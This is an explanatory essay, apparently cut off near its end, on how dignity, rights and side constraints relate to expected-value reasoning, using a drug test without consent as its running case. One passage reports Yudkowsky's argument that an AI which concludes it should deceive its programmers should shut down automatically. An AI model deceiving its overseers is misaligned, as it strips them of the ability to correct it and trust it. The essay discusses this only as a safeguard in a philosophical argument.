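# Weighing dignity, meaning and other non-quantitative moral considerations against expected value

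## Expected value and the considerations it seems to leave out

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The orthodox view in decision theory is that someone uncertain about the outcome should choose the option with the highest expected value. Moral philosophers have been less sure of this view. Much of what people care about in ethics, such as whether an act breaks a promise or violates a right, does not seem to be a quantity, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs in a sum at all.

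For an option A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, the formula is:

EV(A) = P(O₁) × V(O₁) + P(O₂) × V(O₂) + …

Here P(O₁) is the probability that A leads to the first outcome, and V(O₁) is how good that outcome is. Decision theorists usually write "utility" instead of "value", but the two words differ slightly in meaning. The utility of an outcome is the strength of the reasons to bring it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an outcome with twice the welfare need not have twice the utility, since it may be right to be cautious when gambling with large amounts of good. When utility follows some independent measure of goodness, such as lives saved, "expected value" is the natural name.

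### The doctor with three drugs

In a classic example from 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson describes a physician, Jill, whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −100. Suppose also that drug A is sure to give the partial cure, and that B and C are equally likely to be the good drug. Then:

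- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: the same, 0

So Jill should prescribe A. Hardly anyone would disagree, even though A is the one drug she knows is not the best. "Do whatever is most likely to be the best act" therefore cannot be the right rule, since following it would mean choosing between B and C at random. The size of a possible mistake matters as well as its probability, and expected value is a simple way to account for both.

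The result depends on the gaps between the figures. A complete cure is 10 points above a partial one, and death is 190 points below a partial cure, so gambling on a possibly fatal drug has the higher expected value only if a cure is more than 19 times as likely as death. That means accepting almost a 5% risk of death to clear up a rash, which is absurd. With death at −100,000, the risk would have to fall below about 1 in 10,000. The formula doesn't determine which value to give death, so somebody has to choose it.

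### Why choose this way?

One argument for maximizing expected value is that if a gambler makes the same bet over and over, the average winnings per bet will very probably end up close to the bet's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* objects that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and that it is unclear why an average over endless repeats should determine a choice made only once.

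The other argument starts from axioms. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, then utilities can be assigned so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Anyone who rejects the formula has to reject at least one of the four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) goes through them.

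Transitivity requires that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C could start with A, swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back. She would end up with what she started with, less a dollar, after agreeing to every step.

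Continuity requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for sure. So however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking to get something better. Many people deny this when A is their own death and C is a gain of ten dollars, but they would presumably accept the small risk of dying when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

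Independence is the condition that when two gambles share a part, the shared part should make no difference to which one a person prefers. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example of ordinary preferences that violate this condition. One version uses 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, one gamble has 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and the other has 33 that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people now take the gamble that pays $2,500. Yet the two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person picks. No set of utilities fits both preferences, because the first requires 34 × U($2,400) to be greater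 than 33 × U($2,500) + U($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are confused, and others that the condition is too strong.

Completeness, the remaining condition, requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios, but much less plausible when the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

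The four axioms constrain how a person's preferences relate to one another, but they leave open what the utilities measure, so someone can accept all four without accepting that only results matter. The description of an outcome can include who did what to whom, which is why some philosophers try to represent moral prohibitions in the utilities.

### A test of rightness and a method of deciding

Jill can do her sum in her head, but a person who tried to add up every effect of every act on everyone for all time would never get around to acting. Critics have long used this against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such critics confuse an account of what makes an act right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Expected value can be an account of what makes an act right without also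 being a decision procedure.

Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains but did not expect people to go through it before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* offers two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, an investment is good because of its total return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker explains why consequentialists should mostly use rules to make decisions, but warns that it can be awkward to recommend rules for deciding and then give them no part in what makes acts right.

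An objection to expected value may target its use as a method for making decisions or as a test of whether an act is right. If the objection is that people who calculate make bad mistakes, it concerns the method, and a defender can agree with it entirely. The claim that the act with the highest expected value is sometimes wrong challenges the test itself and needs a different answer.

### The consent case

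A doctor can test a drug on one unconscious patient who has not consented. There is a 10% chance that the drug kills the patient, and a 2% chance that the test yields a cure that saves 1,000 people. Counting in lives, the expected gain from running the test is:

0.02 × 1,000 − 0.10 × 1 = 20 − 0.1 = 19.9

A doctor who wants to maximise expected lives saved will run the test. They would still run it if the chance of a cure were just over 1 in 10,000 instead of 2%. Even if the drug were certain to kill the patient, the expected gain would be 19 lives. The most likely result, however, is that the test neither kills the patient nor leads to a cure, which would happen about 88% of the time if the two chances are independent.

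Many people would balk at this. The sum counts the patient's possible death as a tenth of a life, but it leaves out the patient's lack of consent. The total would still be 19.9 if the patient had read about the risks and signed a form.

A defender of expected value can reply that a flat rule against testing without consent might be a better method than case-by-case arithmetic, because doctors who are excited about a drug may well overrate it. If the real chance of a cure were 1 in 20,000, the sum would be 0.05 − 0.1, a small expected loss, and following the rule might save more lives over a career. That seems right about methods. But the probabilities in the consent case are given, and if expected lives saved is the standard of rightness, then running the test is right and the rule gives the wrong answer.

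### What "non-quantitative" can mean

Someone who complains that the sum omits a "non-quantitative" consideration might have any of three things in mind, and people slide between them.

A consideration may seem to be left out because nobody has measured it yet. If word gets out about the doctor, sick people may stay away from the hospital, and some of them will die. Those deaths count like any others, and with decent records somebody could estimate their number and include it in the calculation. Sometimes no such estimate is possible. The long-run effects of an act can be so large that a tiny error in a probability greatly changes the total, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves has described cases of "complex cluelessness", in which there is evidence on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh it. Even then, the missing item is still a consequence, but one of unknown size.

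The complaint may instead be that there is no scale to measure the consideration on. It is hard to say whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, and more facts about the two lives seem unlikely to settle it. Ranking the outcomes would not be enough to calculate expected value, which also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose rain is 60% likely, and a walker ranks a dry walk without an umbrella first, a dry walk with one second and a soaking last. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. Utilities of 8, 4 and 2 keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home is then better, with 4.4 against 4.

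Decision theorists usually measure how far apart outcomes are in value by asking about gambles. A person who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has placed Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This method works well for holidays, but it yields no number when someone cannot say what chance of a cure would make up for using a patient without consent.

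Another objection would remain even if everything could be measured perfectly. In a much-discussed case called Transplant, a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Both outcomes can be compared in lives, and the killing saves more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) still describes the reaction as "universal condemnation", though some utilitarians defend the killing. People who object can accept every figure and still hold that the surgeon should not decide by comparing the totals, because killing one patient to save others is wrong even when it saves more lives.

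Better data would help the doctor predict the effect on the hospital's reputation, but it would not help the doctor answer a patient who woke up and objected that the doctor had no right to do it.

### Constraints, dignity and what an act expresses

That patient is appealing to a non-outcome consideration, a moral reason that does not depend on how good the outcome is. Three kinds come up often.

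A constraint is a moral reason against doing a certain kind of act that is not matched by an equal reason to prevent others from doing it. The second half of this definition separates a constraint from ordinary concern about bad results. Suppose that by testing the drug without consent, the doctor could stop two colleagues from each doing the same to their own patients. Someone who merely wanted fewer such tests would go ahead, since one is fewer than two. If there is a constraint against such tests, as Portmore (2021) defines the term in *Consequentializing Constraints*, the doctor must still refrain. Philosophers who believe in constraints disagree about how strong they are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with views on which a constraint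 may be broken when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

One influential constraint fits the consent case almost exactly. It rests on a right not to be used, without one's consent, merely as a means to good consequences. Its defenders ask whether the good result depends on the victim's body. When someone diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, the five would be saved even if the one were not there. But the doctor cannot get the cure without testing on the patient's body.

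Many philosophers think all persons have dignity, a status that forbids treating them as exchangeable for other goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that the idea that human persons have a basic worth goes back to Cicero.

An expressive reason comes from the attitude or commitment that an act conveys rather than from its effects. Injecting a stranger who cannot object may convey that they are there for the hospital's use, even if they wake up in perfect health and never find out.

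Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of what, if anything, the figure of 19.9 leaves out:

1. Nothing is missing except perhaps further consequences, because only outcomes count, and if the figures are complete the doctor should run the test.
2. The patient's dignity or rights set a limit on what the doctor may do, and the doctor may not weigh that limit against the 1,000 at all.
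3. There is a constraint against the test, but it is what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a threshold constraint, which holds only until enough good is at stake, so the doctor has to ask whether 19.9 expected lives is enough.
4. Running the test would express something about the patient's standing, and that is a reason against it which no list of effects will contain.
5. The lives and the wrong to the patient share no common scale, so it may be that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either.

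## The view that only outcomes count

Consequentialists hold that if the 19.9 leaves anything out, it is only further consequences. They can still count dignity through its effects on people's lives. A patient who learns that a hospital experimented on them may feel degraded for years, and their friends may stop going to doctors. Nearly everyone wants respect from other people, and getting it makes their lives better. Consequentialists include all of this in the sum. They count meaning in the same way, for example when a burial rite comforts a family.

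Consequentialists deny that dignity gives the doctor any further reason once the sum includes these effects. Suppose the patient wakes up healthy, never finds out about the test, and lives just as they would have anyway. If the doctor still had a reason to refrain strong enough to outweigh a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people, those people, who also have dignity, would lose their chance for the sake of something that made no difference to how anyone's life went. Someone who believes in constraints will reply that letting people die is different from using a person without consent. A consequentialist can agree and ask why the difference should matter to the 1,000. This is probably the best argument for the view.

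### 400 lives for certain, or probably 500

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued bluntly for choosing by expected value in "Circular Altruism", a blog post from January 2008. He later reworked it as *Feeling Moral*, on the website Read the Sequences. In his example, a rescuer can either save 400 lives for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives in expectation. Most people choose the certain 400, which Yudkowsky calls foolish.

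He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. Most people now choose the gamble. If 500 people are in danger, only the wording has changed, so anyone who switches has made a mistake. The switch doesn't show which choice was the mistake, and it's no objection to a cautious person who chooses to save 400 people for certain under both descriptions.

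Suppose someone prefers saving 400 people for certain to a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving no one. This preference means that U(400) is greater than 0.9 × U(500), where U is the utility of saving that many people. If saving 400 has a utility of 400, saving 500 must have a utility below about 444, so the last hundred people each count for less than half a life. This could make sense in special cases. If the 500 were the last people on Earth, for example, a 10% chance of losing them all would be much worse than losing 50 for certain. A cautious person could also reject the independence axiom, as some do in response to the Allais paradox. Otherwise, the preference is hard to justify to the additional hundred people.

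If nobody knows which 400 people the safe plan will save, each of the 500 in danger has an 80% chance of living under that plan and a 90% chance under the gamble, so the gamble is better for all of them. But if everyone knows in advance who the 400 are, the gamble lowers each of those people's chance of living from 100% to 90% to give the other hundred a chance. The expected number saved is still 450, but the gamble no longer benefits everyone.

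### Whose feelings?

Some people find it cold to multiply when lives are at stake. Yudkowsky replies, "This isn't about your feelings," and tells them to "shut up and multiply". He argues that the rescuer's discomfort fades, while the people in danger stand to lose decades of life. A rescuer who refuses to calculate because it feels wrong is therefore putting their own minor discomfort above other people's lives.

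One of the real choices he has in mind is whether to raise $700,000 for a single bone marrow transplant or spend it on mosquito nets that would save some 200 children, at $3,500 a child. He also tells of researchers who worked out what a project would cost per life saved and recommended it to a government agency. The agency rejected the report, saying that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then dropped the project. He gives no names, so this is only an anecdote, but it's easy to believe. The agency still had to decide whether to go ahead with the project, and refusing to compare lives with money didn't help the people it would have saved.

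Yudkowsky also argues that enough hiccups would be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks, and that anyone who thinks hiccups are bad at all must accept this or be incoherent. But a person can rank preventing the shark attack above preventing any number of hiccups without contradicting themselves or having circular preferences. They do have to give up the continuity axiom, which is a real drawback.

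There's a bigger gap in the argument. Nobody in the 400-or-500 case wrongs anybody. The rescuer breaks no promise and uses no one's body, so the case is good evidence that rescuers should multiply and very little evidence about whether a doctor may experiment on an unconscious patient. A person who objects to the experiment may feel revulsion, but their reason for objecting is that the experiment wrongs the patient. To call that a matter of the objector's feelings is to assume that they are mistaken about the wrong. (Whether such intuitions are reliable is a separate dispute.)

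### Why consequentialists still want rules

Very few consequentialists want doctors to test drugs on unconscious patients. The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known explanation of how they can avoid recommending it. Utilitarianism.net's profile *Richard Hare* describes his view that moral thinking has an intuitive level and a critical one. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles for daily life, such as not stealing. At the critical level, they work out impartially what is best, including which simple principles are worth having. Hare imagined an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias, who would always think critically, and a "prole" who could only follow intuitions. Real people are somewhere in between and have to know when to switch between the two levels.

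*Two-level utilitarianism*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two of the situations in which Hare wanted people to think critically: when their everyday principles conflict, and when a case is so unusual that it's doubtful whether the principles fit. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objected that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would constantly have to switch to critical thinking. If so, the rules protect much less against bad calculations than they seem to.

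The consent case fits both of Hare's descriptions. "Get consent" conflicts with "save lives when you can", and a test on one patient with a known 2% chance of saving 1,000 people is extremely unusual in medicine. So the doctor ought to think critically, which on the given figures gives 19.9 again.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, a well-known critic of utilitarianism, doubted that anyone could live on both levels. *Moral Thinking and Common Morality* quotes his objection that a person cannot see a situation through their moral dispositions and also see it "in the archangel's way", where those dispositions are just tools for producing good results. The philosopher Gary Varner has developed one reply, which appeals to psychological evidence that people have both a fast, instinctive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. This evidence makes it likely that people can switch between them,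 but it doesn't settle whether someone who has just thought of honesty as a useful device can go back to caring about it in the same way.

### When confidence is a warning sign

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, from October 2008, Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation of why people need rules. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. A revolutionary sincerely believes he will rule better than the king, but his brain produces that belief whether or not it is true, so the belief is poor evidence. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes that, for the good of the tribe, people follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when they believe that doing so would help the tribe.

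He says the rule has no deeper basis and calls it consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up". Creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule. Without it, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also wouldn't apply the human rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. He thinks it could be right for such an AI to kill one person to save five.

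In a companion post, *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky considers an obvious objection. If the trouble is bias, why not correct for it and redo the calculation? In the consent case this is easy. Suppose that only a fraction f of the doctors who feel this confident are right about the 2%, and that the others have a useless drug that is just as dangerous. If they all go ahead, the average result per test is:

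f × 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.10 = 20f − 0.1

This is positive whenever f is more than 0.005. A doctor could believe that 99% of doctors in this position were deluded, and the expected value would still favour the test. But if each test also damaged trust and led frightened patients to stay away from hospitals, causing two expected deaths, more than one confident doctor in ten would have to be right for the total to stay positive. A ban might then save lives. With 100,000 lives at stake instead of 1,000, the required share falls to about one in a thousand. Correcting for bias therefore lowers the estimated benefit but doesn't produce a rule, because a large enough number of lives at stake will always outweigh the correction.

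Yudkowsky's best reply is that the biased brain also makes the correction. A doctor who badly wants to run the test will also overestimate how many doctors like them are right and how many lives are at stake. He adds that some kinds of act go disastrously wrong for reasons nobody thought to include in the calculation. He has also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for less strictness. So people should decide on a rule before they are tempted to break it. He compares this with an AI whose programmers are still working on its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, it should shut down automatically, without first checking whether shutting down is best, because the fault that led it to deception would probably spoil the check too.

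The argument for keeping to the rule works well when someone merely feels sure that today is the exception, because they can know that most people who feel that way are wrong. It doesn't work if they really know that today is the exception, since the rule was meant to guard against that mistake. Yudkowsky imagines telling a philosopher that humans can never have such knowledge, but admits that this seems to him a dodge. He isn't sure that he can endorse absolute injunctions either. One of his examples is a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you. He describes the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid, who was boarding a ferry to sink a German shipment of heavy water when a watchman found him. Haukelid said that he was escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let him stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that it would endanger the mission. Eighteen people died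 when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but says of Haukelid's choice that he still "can't say a word against it".

### Dignity in bits

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He had concluded that humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe, and he argued that people in the field should stop setting their hearts on survival and instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Ladish took most of this to be serious in a reply that month, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.

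Yudkowsky uses "dignity" to mean a quantity, which he measures by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the base-2 logarithm of the odds is the log odds in bits. At very low odds, each doubling of the chance adds about one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 2:98 | 1.01 | 1 point |
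| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 51:49 | 0.06 | 1 point |

The two gains have the same expected value, because each means that one more future in a hundred contains survivors, but going from 1% to 2% is worth more than 17 times as much as the other when measured in dignity.

The two measures can also rank plans differently. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while a second is equally likely to leave it with a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The second plan gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who simply wants people to survive should choose it. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the first plan, so someone maximising dignity would turn it down. Log odds make more sense as a way of keeping score in the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets does better to focus on multiplying the bankroll than to risk all of it on one good bet, and people who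 expect many more chances to improve humanity's odds are in a similar position.

Yudkowsky's reasons for using the word "dignity" were largely psychological. Doubling a tiny chance still leaves a tiny chance, and people find it hard to keep working for that. They may also start to believe in bad plans because the alternative is despair. A person who aims at dignity can make visible progress while being honest about the odds. Dignity in this sense is a way of getting people to do what Yudkowsky thinks has the best effects, not a status that forbids anything.

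Ladish accepts the goal for the sake of argument but objects to the wording, because "dying with dignity" suggests to him a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly "plays to their outs" by working out which unlikely draws could still win the game and planning for one of them. Ladish says the strategy is the same and only the mindset is different. A commenter on his post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe don't know all their outs and might do something drastic because they wrongly believe it is the only hope. Ladish agreed that this was a risk but was more worried about people giving up on finding good plans. Neither of them argued that dignity matters apart from survival. They disagreed about which slogan would lead people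 to behave better, an empirical question on which nobody had much evidence beyond their own reactions.

### George and Jim

Williams's most famous objection to utilitarianism is about what it does to the person who has to act. He gives two cases in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. George opposes chemical weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the research more enthusiastically. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where a captain named Pedro is about to have twenty innocent captives shot. Pedro offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to kill one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. The captives beg Jim to accept.

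A utilitarian has to conclude that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the answer about Jim was probably right. He objected mainly that a utilitarian must find both answers obvious, because utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what they themselves do. If Jim refuses and Pedro kills twenty people, a utilitarian counts this as exactly as bad as Jim killing them.

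Utilitarians often try to soften such verdicts by counting more consequences, such as that shooting a man might ruin Jim's life or lead others to do the same. Williams explains well why this doesn't help. If Jim is miserable because he thinks he did wrong, his misery is irrational by utilitarian standards, and in any case it is one man's feelings against nineteen lives. Few people could follow his example, because hardly anyone will ever be in his position.

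If Jim refused, he could be accused of "self-indulgent squeamishness", which is the same charge about feelings that Yudkowsky makes. Williams answers that this accusation only works on someone who already sees their own moral feelings as a utilitarian would. He then asks whether utilitarians should count irrational feelings at all. Suppose a prejudiced majority can't stand the sight of a small and harmless minority. If utilitarians count the majority's discomfort, they may have to favour driving the minority out. If they exclude it because a rational person wouldn't feel it, then Jim's horror at shooting a man shouldn't count either. Marshall (2025) reads Williams as defending that horror, on the grounds that some ethical feelings don't reduce to any system, so Jim may reasonably have misgivings even if shooting is best.

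Norcross (1997) gives one of several consequentialist replies in *Consequentialism and commitment*, distinguishing a test of whether an act is right from a method of deciding what to do. A consequentialist can act directly out of love for a friend, or loyalty to a principle, without first calculating the consequences and without self-deception. This seems right about friendship, but it helps less with George, who has found that his principle leads to a worse result and has to decide whether to keep to it anyway.

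In *Against commitment*, Venkatesh (2022) reads Williams as objecting that utilitarians can't be fully committed to their deepest projects because they must treat them as things they might have to give up. Venkatesh replies that people depend on one another so much that several attractive non-utilitarian principles require the same thing. He also thinks that the kind of commitment Williams wanted can cut a person off from other people. That is a good point against George, because refusing the weapons job does nothing for the people the weapons might kill. But it doesn't refute the idea that Pedro is responsible for the killings he commits in a way that Jim isn't. A consequentialist can accept that idea only as a useful way of assigning blame.

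### The verdict on the consent case

On these figures, a consequentialist would conclude that the doctor should run the test. They can regret the missing consent and count its effects, but those effects would have to be large to change the conclusion. The test would be wrong if news of it led to more than 19.9 expected deaths among people too frightened to see a doctor, but still right if the news led to two, or if nobody ever found out.

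A consequentialist could also count the lack of consent as bad in itself, as part of the outcome, but it would have to be as bad as 19.9 deaths to change the answer. Even then, the doctor should run the test if that would stop two colleagues from running their own without consent. A better outcome could still outweigh any claim the patient had.

Jim's case shows how much people must accept if only outcomes count. Shooting the captive saves a net nineteen lives, and so does the doctor's act if the drug is certain to kill the patient. Yet many people would let Jim shoot and would be appalled by the doctor. The captive would have died anyway and was begging Jim to accept, whereas the doctor's patient was in no danger and agreed to nothing. These differences might explain the reactions, but a consequentialist can't give them any weight of their own if the further effects are the same.

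The verdict is about the act, so a consequentialist can still want a hospital to forbid such tests, dismiss doctors who run them and train students to find the idea unthinkable. On this view, a doctor who broke the ban would have acted rightly if their figures were correct, but the hospital might still be right to dismiss them.

A consequentialist can ask the patient to imagine all 1,001 people before anyone knew who would be the patient and who would need the cure. Agreeing to the test would have raised each person's chance of survival by about two percentage points, so each had a good reason to agree. But the actual patient doesn't have that reason, because they already know which of the 1,001 they are.

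## Dignity and rights as limits that are not weighed

Some philosophers would say that the doctor may not test the drug without consent, whatever the test's expected value, so nobody needs to persuade the patient of anything.

People who hold this view can still use expected value, but only to choose among options that wrong no one. Suppose the patient will wake up in a week, waiting does no harm, and there is a one in four chance that they will agree to the test. The doctor can test now, for an expected gain of 19.9 lives, or wait and ask, for 0.25 × 19.9, or about 5. A consequentialist tests now. Someone who believes in limits rules out testing now, even if the expected gain were 19,900 lives, and then waits because 5 is better than none.

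### Price and dignity

The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something equivalent can replace a thing that has a price, but a thing with dignity "admits of no equivalent". Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity, and so does humanity, so far as it is capable of morality. Kant held that nobody can bring dignity into "computation or comparison" with price.

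Kant says that a person is an end "never to be acted against", rather than an end that people should bring about. A goal such as wealth gives people a reason to produce more of it, whereas a person's dignity gives others a reason not to do certain things to that person, and they can't make up for doing them by keeping more people alive. Treating each person as infinitely valuable wouldn't produce this limit, because a surgeon who killed one patient to save five would be giving up one infinite value for five, and comparing the totals would hardly give the surgeon a reason to stop.

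In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues on similar grounds that speaking of the "value" of humanity is misleading and that "status" is the better word. Kant required people to act only on principles that could hold for everyone. On Bader's account, that "everyone" includes anyone with dignity.

Kant also thought that violating someone's rights uses them merely as a means, because they can't share the purpose of what is done to them. The patient may want the disease cured without agreeing to a 10% chance of dying for a cure. Kant did think people have a duty to promote the happiness of others, so the 1,000 matter to him too, but the doctor has to help them in some other way.

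### Why a constraint isn't a goal

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave limits of this kind their usual name, "side constraints", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimize rights violations. An official with that goal could punish an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several others. Side constraints forbid this, because the official may pursue any goal, including fewer violations, only by means that violate nobody's rights.

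Nozick's reason for treating rights as limits was that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and the same person gets the benefit. When one person suffers for others, the benefit goes to different people, and no larger being comes out ahead.

Giving violations more weight cannot turn the goal of minimizing them into a constraint against committing them. Suppose each test without consent counts as −M, and five colleagues will each run one unless the doctor runs one first. Testing then totals −M and refraining totals −5M, so testing has the higher score for every positive M, and the gap widens as M grows.

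One repair is to have each person count only their own violations. Testing then scores −M for the doctor and refraining scores 0, as believers in constraints want. But suppose the doctor has already set five pumps to inject five unconscious patients, now regrets it, and can stop the pumps only by experimenting on a sixth. All the violations would be the doctor's own, so experimenting on the sixth patient again scores higher. Many people think it would still be wrong. The sum can match that judgment only by counting just what the doctor does from now on, and this restriction reproduces the constraint without explaining it.

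### One breach to prevent five

In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid a terrible act even when committing it once would prevent five such acts. This challenge is harder to answer than the argument for saving more lives, because the five potential victims have exactly the same right as the one.

Thomas Nagel's answer is about the person who acts. Someone who uses a victim as a means has to aim at the wrong and adjust their actions to make sure it happens. If the patient began to stir during the test, the doctor would have to sedate them again. A doctor who refrains has no such aim, even if they foresee what the colleagues will do. Nagel identifies a real difference between the two doctors, but he seems to put it in the wrong place. The patient's complaint is about what is happening to the patient, and the doctor's intentions are secondary.

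Frances Kamm, and Nagel in later work, start from the victim's status. If the doctor may use one patient to prevent five breaches, then anyone may be used whenever that would prevent enough breaches, including each of the five. A constraint against this makes everyone "inviolable" to that extent. This status depends on what is permissible, not on how many breaches occur. The five therefore keep it even while the colleagues are wronging them, because what the colleagues do is still forbidden, and the doctor can't protect it by breaking the constraint.

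Shelly Kagan objected that removing the constraint would also benefit people by making them more "saveable", since others could do more to rescue them. A defender of the constraint then has to explain why being inviolable is the higher status. They can answer that if people were highly saveable, everyone's body would be available to whoever needed it most, which is just what dignity rules out. That seems a fair account of what believers in constraints care about, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already care about it.

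### Reasons not to act on reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described how one consideration can defeat another without outweighing it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he imagines a father, Colin, who is choosing a school for his son. If Colin picks an expensive school, he can't leave his job to write a book. But he has promised his wife to decide only by what is best for the boy. The promise gives him a reason not to act on his wish to write the book when he chooses the school, even though the book matters to him as much as before. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason.

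When one reason outweighs another, adding enough to the weaker side will reverse the result. An exclusionary reason, however, rules out other reasons because of their kind, regardless of their strength, so whether the book would be good or a masterpiece makes no difference to Colin's decision.

Medical consent seems to work in the same way. Doctors operate on unconscious accident victims without consent to save their lives, and hardly anyone objects. Suppose that lack of consent had a fixed weight, W, measured in lives. W would have to be less than 1 for the emergency operation to be right and more than 19.9 for the drug test to be wrong, which is impossible. Both verdicts make sense if lack of consent excludes benefits to other people from consideration but not benefits to the patient. Someone who prefers weighing could reply that W is smaller in the emergency because the victim would almost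 certainly agree. That would make the two verdicts consistent, but they would have to explain why the patient's probable agreement changes the weight so much.

Raz's idea describes the form a limit takes but not what justifies it. Colin has to leave the book out of his decision because he promised to. The patient in the consent case has made no arrangement with anybody, so the limit must be grounded in something about the patient, which many philosophers say is dignity.

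### What people mean by dignity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, "dignity" mostly meant high rank until about the middle of the nineteenth century and had no settled use as a name for the worth of all persons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it still means high rank, but that everyone now holds that rank because ordinary people gained the rights that nobles once kept for themselves. Dignity in this sense is a status, and a list of rights specifies what it involves.

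Other writers use "dignity" for an inner worth that people have whatever their society thinks of them, and that explains why they have rights. Worth is harder to treat as a limit, because one can ask whether five people have five times as much of it as one person. That question makes little sense about a status such as being a voter, since one person's right to vote doesn't shrink when millions of others have it too.

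The philosopher Michael Rosen identifies a further meaning of dignity, which is respectful treatment. A nurse who draws the curtain and speaks kindly is treating a patient with dignity in this sense. The doctor could do the same during the test and still violate the patient's status. A careless porter might fail to treat someone with dignity by leaving them half-dressed in a corridor, yet not be using them for anything.

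### Does the word add anything?

In a 2003 editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a "useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. According to an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, Macklin thinks that people who appeal to dignity at the end of life really want patients to make their own decisions about treatment. She thinks the word elsewhere stands in for confidentiality or a ban on abuse, and that at worst people use it as a slogan in place of an argument.

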